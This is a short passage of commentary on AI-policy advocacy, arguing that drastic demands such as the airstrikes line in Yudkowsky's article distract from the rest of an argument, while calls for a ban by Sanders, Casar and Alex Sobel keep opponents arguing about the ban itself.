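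There is clearer evidence that drastic demands do a smaller harm, which is to distract from the rest of an argument. One sentence about airstrikes dominated discussion of Yudkowsky's article, much as TechRadar's headline dominated discussion of Jacob Stokes's report in 2026. Sanders, Casar and Alex Sobel have all called for a ban without mentioning bombs, so their opponents have had to argue about the ban.
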